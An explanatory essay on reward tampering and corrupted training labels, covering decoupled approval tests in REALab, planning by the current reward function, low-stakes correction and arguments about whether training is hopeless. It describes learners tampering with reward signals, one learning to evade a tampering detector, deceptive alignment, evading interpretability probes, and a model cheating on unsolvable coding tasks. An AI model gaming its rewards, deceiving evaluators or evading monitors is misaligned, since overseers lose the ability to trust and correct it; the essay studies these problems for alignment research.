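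The independence is also easy to lose. In one version of the method, the learner keeps a running estimate of each action's rating. Its preferences shift during training, so it tends to ask about tampering most when it also tampers most, and the inflated ratings go mostly to tampering. The researchers corrected this by making larger updates from the answers to questions the learner rarely asks. In the two-action example, the learner preferred the intended action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs with the correction, 15 without it, and none without decoupling.

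### Tests in REALab

*REALab* is a simulated three-dimensional world in which physical objects carry the feedback. In the main task, the learner moves around a room and collects apples. A program reports each rating by setting the distance between two blocks, which the learner can push or carry. Moving one block falsifies a single rating, while moving the other falsifies every later rating.

Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the recorded rating ever differed from the true one by more than 10. The table gives some of their results.

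| What the learner was trained on | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards it could not influence | 6% | 14.8 |

A learner with no reason to tamper still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so decoupled approval did as well on this measure as secure rewards. In the version with running estimates, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%.

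Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from using approval at all. A learner trained on approval tries to get the highest rating for its next action and does not plan for later ratings, so this one had no reason to look for the blocks, though it used them when it happened to pass by. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering.

The detector shows how a helper can fail once training begins to reward fooling it. The detector caught every episode with tampering when the learner had not trained against it. The learner that did train against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and ended up tampering undetected in 46% of episodes.

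These results are averages over only two training runs for most methods. The approval also came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, so the experiment assumed accurate verdicts. Decoupling might make human evaluators' verdicts worse, because the evaluators would have to judge actions whose results they never see.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

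A system that picks the plan with the highest predicted reward may detect that it could rewrite its *reward function*, the program that calculates the reward. Suppose one plan would collect three diamonds for a reward of 3, and another would change the program so that it always returns 100. The system picks the second plan because it predicts a reward of 100.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, analyses an older proposal to score every plan with the system's current reward function. If that function counts diamonds, a plan that collects three diamonds scores 3, and a plan that tampers with the function and collects none scores 0. The system therefore has no incentive to tamper, even without a rule against it.

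But the current function may be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, it rewards rocks when the user wants diamonds, and the user will correct it if the system passes by. A system that scores plans by its current function, and predicts that the correction would change its later actions, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. The paper's remedy is a system that plans as though its current function would guide all its future actions. This system has no reason to avoid the user or alter the function, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

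This result holds only if the reward function affects the world solely through the system's actions. If others could read the function, the system might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate. The function must also score the state of the world, not its own future settings.

A sound reward function can still receive false information. The system might stick pictures of diamonds on its camera, and a function that counts diamonds in the camera's view would give it a high score. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues discuss a function that scores the system's beliefs about the world instead, since the system would know that the pictures were fake. That function would have to read those beliefs correctly, which brings back the difficulty of getting the SmartVault's AI to report what it knows about the diamond. The researchers also leave open how to specify a good reward function. Their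 method suits systems that plan with an explicit reward function, which a language model trained on ratings may not have.

### Keeping the learner away from its training data

The simplest way to stop a learner from changing its labels is to finish writing them before the learner exists. Developers can keep a separate copy of the labels and compare it with what the training algorithm reads, which would also reveal some accidental changes. *REALab* describes training on data collected in advance as a way to remove or severely limit opportunities for tampering.

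Developers would rarely want to train only once on labels fixed in advance. They usually release a system, collect new data on how it behaves, and train it again, so the learner can influence the next set of labels. An earlier AI may also have helped produce the first set. Labels fixed in advance can still be wrong, and they cannot cover situations the developers didn't foresee.

Separating the learner from the training system offers similar protection. A robot in one room cannot easily alter a computer in another, and a program that plays a simulated game may have no way to change its score except by playing. Separation is harder when the job requires contact with the evaluator, as it does for an assistant that talks to the people who rate it. It also doesn't prevent programming errors, such as the reversed sign that turned labellers' low ratings into rewards. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues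 expect that a sufficiently capable system would get around most barriers, so they prefer designs that give it no incentive to do so.

### Correcting errors later

Labels might not need to be correct at every moment if developers can repair the damage. Christiano's *Low Stakes Alignment* (2021) calls a situation *low-stakes* if a small number of decisions can't matter much. When a system meets a new kind of case, it may perform badly for a while, but people can label the new cases and retrain it before the losses add up, so they don't have to anticipate every difficult case.

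The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always does what people want, to roughly

ρ × *k* × √*T*,

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost, *k* is the number of decisions before retraining takes effect and *T* is the total number of decisions. Suppose ρ is $1 and *k* is 100. Leaving out a constant factor, the limit for a million decisions is $100,000, or 10 cents each. For 100 million decisions it is $1 million, or 1 cent each. If a single decision could cost $10 billion, the limit would be too high to be of any use.

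Christiano bases the formula on a known result for a simple class of learning problems. Neural networks are outside that class, and he expects a similar limit for them but cannot prove it. The argument also assumes that people can train on a good measure of what they want. He introduced the low-stakes setting to isolate the problem of finding that measure, so the setting does not solve the problem of getting true verdicts. He warns that things could still go very wrong through thousands of small changes that nobody understood.

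The setting also requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or take control of resources. Suppose each wrong decision costs $1, and retraining normally corrects a mistake after 100 decisions, for a total loss of $100. If one wrong decision changes the rating software so that it approves everything the system does, retraining reinforces the mistake instead. With a million decisions left to make, the loss could reach $1 million, even though no single decision costs more than $1. The formula leaves out this loss because it assumes that the labels used for retraining stay correct.

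Later correction is therefore useful for mistakes that leave the evaluator and the record intact. Developers who rely on it must stop the learner from gaining control of the labels between rounds of training, even if they can tolerate many other errors.

| Method | Condition it protects | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Debate and AI-assisted evaluation | The verdict is true | People can judge the parts and combine them correctly, and the learner cannot exploit the helper or the judge |
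| Decoupled approval | The record matches the verdict | Verdicts are accurate, and any corruption is the same whichever action the question concerns |
| Judging plans by the current reward function | The reward calculation stays intact | The function is right or people can correct it, and it receives accurate information |
| Finishing the labels before training | The record and the copy used in training stay unaltered | The verdicts were true and cover the cases that matter later |
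| Separating the learner from the training system | The record and the copy used in training stay unaltered | The learner finds no way through, and its job does not give it influence over the evaluator |
| Correcting errors later | None directly, but it limits the cost of failures | No error does great harm or captures the labels before retraining, and the new labels are correct |

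## Whether training is hopeless if the labels cannot be trusted

Every method in the table depends on some feedback that the learner does not control. If no such feedback existed, one could argue that training is hopeless:

1. Training shapes a learner only through the recorded signal.
2. If the learner determines that signal, training reinforces whatever secures it.
3. Further training meant as a repair uses the same signal.
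4. Any check that developers trained or validated with that signal inherits its faults.

Developers therefore cannot rely on any amount of training to produce the behaviour they intend.

The conclusion is about what developers can rely on, so a learner that turned out well by luck would not refute it. The second premise is conditional, so the conclusion follows only if the learner works out which kind of answer is being rewarded. Most of the disagreement is about whether and when it does.

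### Who has argued this

Several writers defend parts of the argument. Arbital's *Environmental goals* gives the reasoning behind the first premise, using an apricot in place of the strawberry. Training adjusts the AI's behaviour based on its camera images and rewards, but the apricot is an object in the room, separate from both.

The premise is too strong if taken literally. Friedl and colleagues define a training strategy to include the choice of training cases and of the learning algorithm as well as the signal, and developers control both choices. The signal is only the part of training that contains a judgement of the learner's answers.

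Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defends the second premise in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, the list of dangers that includes his claim about human raters. He argues that a reward is not a reliable sign of good behaviour, because a system can also earn it by deceiving, corrupting or replacing the people who give it. He concludes that "an AGI strongly optimizing on that signal will kill you", where AGI means an AI with broad, human-level abilities or better.

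The third premise comes up in Yudkowsky's strawberry example. One might add another person, User3, who presses an override button whenever User2 accepts a fake. Yudkowsky answers that the AI could also model User3, then manipulate or bypass her. *AI Deception* (2025) generalises the point, claiming that attempts to remove deception select for forms that are harder to detect.

On the fourth premise, Bowkis and colleagues note that AI agents trained against the same reward model inherit its systematic biases. If those agents assess a newer model, they may all make the same mistakes. If agents invented their own measures of safety, any flaw in a measure would also affect all later research that used it.

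Byrnes (2025) makes the strongest overall claim in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, arguing that rewards based only on visible behaviour will eventually produce an AI that pretends to cooperate while it looks for a chance to seize power. He reasons that the learner cannot tell a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Byrnes quite concludes that training is hopeless. Yudkowsky expects the first serious failure to leave nobody to try again, but he does not say that the problem would be impossible with unlimited attempts. Byrnes thinks that rewards based partly on an AI's internal workings might avoid the problem. He also claims only that the AI would want to escape control, not that it would get the opportunity.

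### Four grades of failure

How much of the argument holds depends on how the labels fail. Suppose the strawberry AI can either try to fetch a real strawberry, which works 90% of the time, or make a fake, which always works. Each press of User2's button gives the AI a reward of 1.

The mildest failure is a rare random error. Say User2 recognises every fake, but in 5% of cases her finger slips and she records the opposite of what she meant. An attempt to fetch a real strawberry then earns 0.86 on average and a fake earns 0.05, so training still favours real ones. More training does no harm, because the slips average out. Developers can also still use her labels to test a detector of fakes. A detector that is right 80% of the time will agree with her labels 77% of the time, and developers who know how often she slips can calculate the 80% from the 77%.

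Now suppose User2 makes no random mistakes but accepts every strawberry made of wax. Wax strawberries earn 1 and real ones earn 0.9, so training favours wax. Asking her for more labels repeats the mistake, and a detector that misses all wax strawberries can agree with her perfectly. But because her mistake is consistent, the developers can correct for it once somebody cuts a strawberry open. They can add that test so that wax earns nothing, and the next round of training favours real strawberries again. The third and fourth premises hold here only while everyone relies on her.

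Errors can also grow with the learner's capability. Suppose each new version of the AI makes better fakes.

| Version of the AI | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward for trying to fetch a real strawberry | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average reward for a fake | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Training favours real strawberries for the first three versions and fakes for the fourth. Developers who judged the method by its first three results would expect it to keep working. They could give User2 scales, and this might cut the fakes' reward to 0.30 until the AI learned to match the weight of a real strawberry. The outcome depends on whether the evaluators improve faster than the learner.

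Some evidence suggests that bad behaviour increases with difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of its attempts at coding tasks that had no solution. They add that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, so the figure does not show that evaluators are already falling behind.

Developers could stage opportunities to cheat and penalise any AI that takes one. Byrnes recommends this as a test but doubts that it would change what the AI wants. The AI may learn only which ways of cheating get caught, just as a prisoner repeatedly caught and punished for trying to escape learns which routes to avoid but would still leave if a riot opened the gates.

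A commenter on his post replied that evaluators do not have to be perfect. They only have to be good enough that the learner cannot systematically exploit them, and Byrnes seemed to assume a flawless opponent and flawed helpers. The strawberry figures support the commenter up to a point, since User2 can accept 80% of fakes and training will still favour real strawberries. But this assumes that the AI must choose one method for every case. If version 3 could tell in advance which fakes would pass, it could make those and fetch a real strawberry the rest of the time, for an average reward of

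80% × 1 + 20% × 0.9 = 0.98.

Even version 1 would earn 0.92 this way, more than the 0.90 for always fetching real ones. Byrnes's argument is therefore strong for a learner that can predict its evaluator's mistakes, and much weaker for one that cannot.

In the last case, the AI sets its own labels by building the small robot that runs to the button and presses it. The reward is 1 whether the pedestal holds a strawberry, a scarf or nothing, so it carries no information about strawberries. Further training with the button reinforces building the robot. An override button does not help if the robot can reach that too, and neither does a detector tested against the record of button presses.

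A model that can set its own labels may not do so. In the appendices to *Without specific countermeasures*, on the blog Cold Takes, Cotra describes how Alex, her imagined model, might alter its recorded scores, but she is unsure how often it would. Opportunities might be rare, and developers who later discovered the tampering could penalise it retroactively or retrain the model.

The table compares the four cases. The first premise, in its weaker form, holds in all of them.

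| Kind of failure | Does the learner determine the signal? | Does further training repeat the fault? | Do checks inherit the fault? | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare random errors | No | No, the errors average out | No, developers can correct for the error rate | No |
| Fixed systematic errors | Only where the evaluator has a blind spot | Yes, until someone finds the blind spot | Yes, if they rely on the same evaluator | No |
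| Errors that grow with capability | More and more | Yes, unless evaluators keep up | More and more | Only if evaluators fall behind for good |
| Labels the learner sets | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the learner can reach the signal they use | Yes, while the learner controls every signal |

Training is completely hopeless only while the learner has complete control over the labels. If someone dismantles the robot and guards the button, User2's presses carry information again.

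### Learners that fall short of the best possible reward

The theorem about learnable mistakes covers only learners that get the highest possible reward, so a real learner might not end up pursuing the signal.

In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes considers an AI that learns as the human brain does and is trained with a reward button. He expects it to want someone to press the button, much as a person can become addicted to a drug. A commenter was less confident, suggesting that the AI might regard the button's influence as foreign to its other goals and remove it. The commenter thought it might also come to want the mental state that the press causes, or something with no clear connection to any button.

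The commenter's doubts weaken the prediction that training would produce a button-seeker. They do little to help the developers, though, because none of the alternative goals is to produce a strawberry. Even if imperfect training produces a learner that doesn't pursue the signal, that gives no reason to expect it to pursue what the developers intended.

### A bias towards honesty

A learner's inductive bias toward simple rules could lead it to honesty despite some wrong labels, if honesty is the simpler rule. Byrnes replies that learners can easily learn exceptions. The game-playing program MuZero can learn that touching the ghosts in *Pac-Man* is bad except when they turn blue, so a future AI could learn that breaking rules is bad except when nobody will notice. He grants that simplicity might decide between rules that fit the learner's experience equally well, but thinks that experience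 of successful cheating would outweigh it.

The comparison makes the exception look simpler than it is. A ghost's colour is visible on the screen, but predicting what nobody will notice requires a model of the people watching. A very capable learner may already have such a model, and then the exception adds little complexity. For a weaker learner, the bias could outweigh a limited number of systematic errors, as in the error budget. The bias offers much less protection once the learner sets its own labels, because every successful use of the robot adds to the evidence the bias has to outweigh, and nothing limits the number of uses.

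### Labels recorded in advance

A learner cannot influence labels that people finished before it existed, but those labels don't settle what it will do in situations they don't cover. Yudkowsky describes an approach called *conservatism*, in which the AI looks for plans that resemble the approved ones as closely as possible. If all the strawberries in the training cases came from one supermarket, it buys the same brand from the same shop. It has no reason to try plastic or robots, because none of the training cases included them.

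The approach limits what the AI can do. Byrnes points out that a penalty on unfamiliar situations would also stop it from coming up with new ideas. Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's list that the tasks people would most need a powerful AI for are very different from any they could safely and cheaply train it on.

Another commenter on Byrnes's post proposed a penalty that shrinks as the AI learns. The AI would estimate how good each plan is and how uncertain that estimate is, then subtract, say, five times the uncertainty. A supermarket strawberry with an estimated value of 0.90 and an uncertainty of 0.01 would score 0.85, while a garden strawberry with an estimated value of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.10 would score 0.45, so the AI would go to the supermarket. If small, safe tests reduced the uncertainty about garden strawberries to 0.01, their score would rise to 0.90 and the AI could switch to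 them.

This protection works only as long as the tests give true results. If User2 approves a plastic strawberry in every test, the AI becomes more certain about plastic strawberries too, and their penalty disappears.

### Training before the learner can interfere

Developers might also finish shaping a learner's goals before it can influence its labels. Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* explains why a model might not become deceptive in the meantime. A model that behaves well only to escape oversight later must care more about what it can achieve after escaping than about everything it gives up until then. Because training takes so long, this requires a very long-term goal.

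Suppose a model's goals concern only its current task. If a step of gradient descent extended those goals over a slightly longer period, deception would still not help the model achieve them, and the model would become slightly worse at the task. Wheaton therefore does not expect training to take that step.

His argument assumes that long-term goals have no other use in training. One of Byrnes's commenters expects developers to reward AI systems for the results of longer and longer tasks, possibly lasting years. Such training could favour long-term goals directly, because a model that plans ahead would do the tasks better.

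In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky objects that some problems cannot appear early. Developers cannot train a learner on a real opportunity to overpower them before it is strong enough to succeed. They could stage a weaker version, but he expects this to produce local fixes that break once the learner thinks in very different ways. He also guesses that if deception appears about as early as a typical problem does, around half of the other problems will appear later. He bases this estimate on admitted ignorance, not observation.

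These replies show only that early success might not last. Like Turner's rubbish-collecting robot, an AI that already wanted real strawberries would have a reason not to press the button falsely. Its later control over the labels would then do no damage, although the developers could no longer correct any mistakes left over from early training. The argument that training is hopeless is therefore much stronger for training that happens after the learner gains control of the labels than for training that finished before.

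### Evidence from inside the model

Developers can also examine a model's internal activity, which provides evidence that need not depend on judging its behaviour. The impossibility theorem for perfect labels covers only feedback on behaviour. Friedl and colleagues list feedback based on a model's internal workings as future work.

If developers use such readings as a training signal, the third premise may apply again. *Deep Deceptiveness* warns that penalising deceptive thoughts found by an interpretability tool, which reads a model's internal workings, also trains the model to evade the tool. The model's deception may then become unreadable. One of Byrnes's commenters also suggested that an AI could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity. Byrnes partly agreed, since he does not think every reward based on internal states would avoid the problem.

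Developers can avoid much of this pressure by keeping the readings out of training and using them only to decide which models to trust. How far they can then trust a model depends on how often training produces an honest one. Suppose a probe passes every honest model and catches 90% of dishonest ones. If half of all training runs produce an honest model, about 9% of the models that pass are dishonest, but that share rises to about 91% if only one run in 100 produces an honest model. A good probe therefore helps most when training already has a reasonable chance of success.

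Someone also has to establish that the probe catches 90%. Bowkis and colleagues class such probes as indirect measures. People must judge how relevant these measures are to safety, and those judgements can be systematically wrong. Validating a probe against answers that the learner supplied or altered would bring back the fourth premise. Validating it against answers that people can check independently avoids that problem, but does not show whether the probe works on questions nobody can check.

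### Missing an objective that is correct

Training can also go wrong when nothing is the matter with the labels. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, criticise what they call the *Objective Satisfaction Assumption*, the belief that a trained model does as well as possible on its objective across all the situations it will meet. They divide its shortfall into three parts:

- *approximation error*, because the network cannot represent the best possible rule;
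- *estimation error*, because the training cases are only a sample of the real ones;
- *optimisation error*, because training stops before it finds the best fit to that sample.

Suppose User2 labels every picture correctly and the learner has to recognise strawberries. The best possible rule is wrong on 1% of new pictures, because some are too blurred to classify. The best rule the network can represent is wrong on 2%. The rule that best fits the training pictures is wrong on 5%, because those pictures all came from one supermarket. Training stops early, at a rule that is wrong on 6%. The three errors are the gaps between these successive rates: 1, 3 and 1 percentage points, for a total of 5.

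Maier and colleagues state that none of the three can be negative, but optimisation error sometimes is, because stopping early can give a rule that does better on new pictures, such as one that is wrong on only 4%. The total still cannot be negative, and their conclusion that real models almost surely fall short of the objective holds. That conclusion is modest by itself, though, since a single avoidable mistake is enough to establish it.

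The argument for a more alarming conclusion adds that the objective is also wrong. Human preferences are too vague and inconsistent for any formula to capture fully, so the score that training raises will differ from what the developers want. Strong optimisation can then raise the score at the expense of what they want, an effect known as *Goodhart's law*.

For example, suppose developers pick the highest-scoring of many candidate models. Their true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a model's score normally equals its quality. One candidate in 1,000 has a loophole, unrelated to its quality, that adds 50 to 1,000 points to its score.

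| Number of candidates | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one has a loophole | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Average true quality of the winner | about 9 | about 7 | about 5 |

With 10,000 candidates, the developers do no better than picking one at random. If loopholes also reduced quality, the developers would do worse.

In the mathematical results that Maier and colleagues cite, the outcome depends mainly on whether extreme values are more common in the error or in the true quality. Developers cannot measure this without a formula for what they want. Maier and colleagues therefore call for limiting optimisation, by stopping training early or restricting the size of models. They treat the harmful case as a plausible default, because complicated goals leave many ways for the score to go wrong. Their worry is reasonable, but the results cover only certain families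 of probability distributions, and nobody has shown that the harmful ones describe real training.

Training can fall short of its objective even when the objective is correct, which is a separate reason for doubt. Perfect labels would remove the grounds for calling training hopeless, but they wouldn't fix this shortfall, because the strawberry pictures would still come from one supermarket. A perfect training method would fix the shortfall, but if the learner sets the labels, the method would only make it better at setting them. The remedies can even conflict. Stopping training early can leave a model further from its objective, which is a loss if the objective is right and may be a protection if it is wrong.

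Both problems occur together in *performativity*, where a model changes the conditions that produce its own data. A recommendation system does this when its suggestions alter what users like, and an AI that presses its own reward button would be an extreme case. Maier and colleagues leave performativity out of their main argument because they consider research on it too preliminary. The argument therefore assumes that the learner cannot change its objective.
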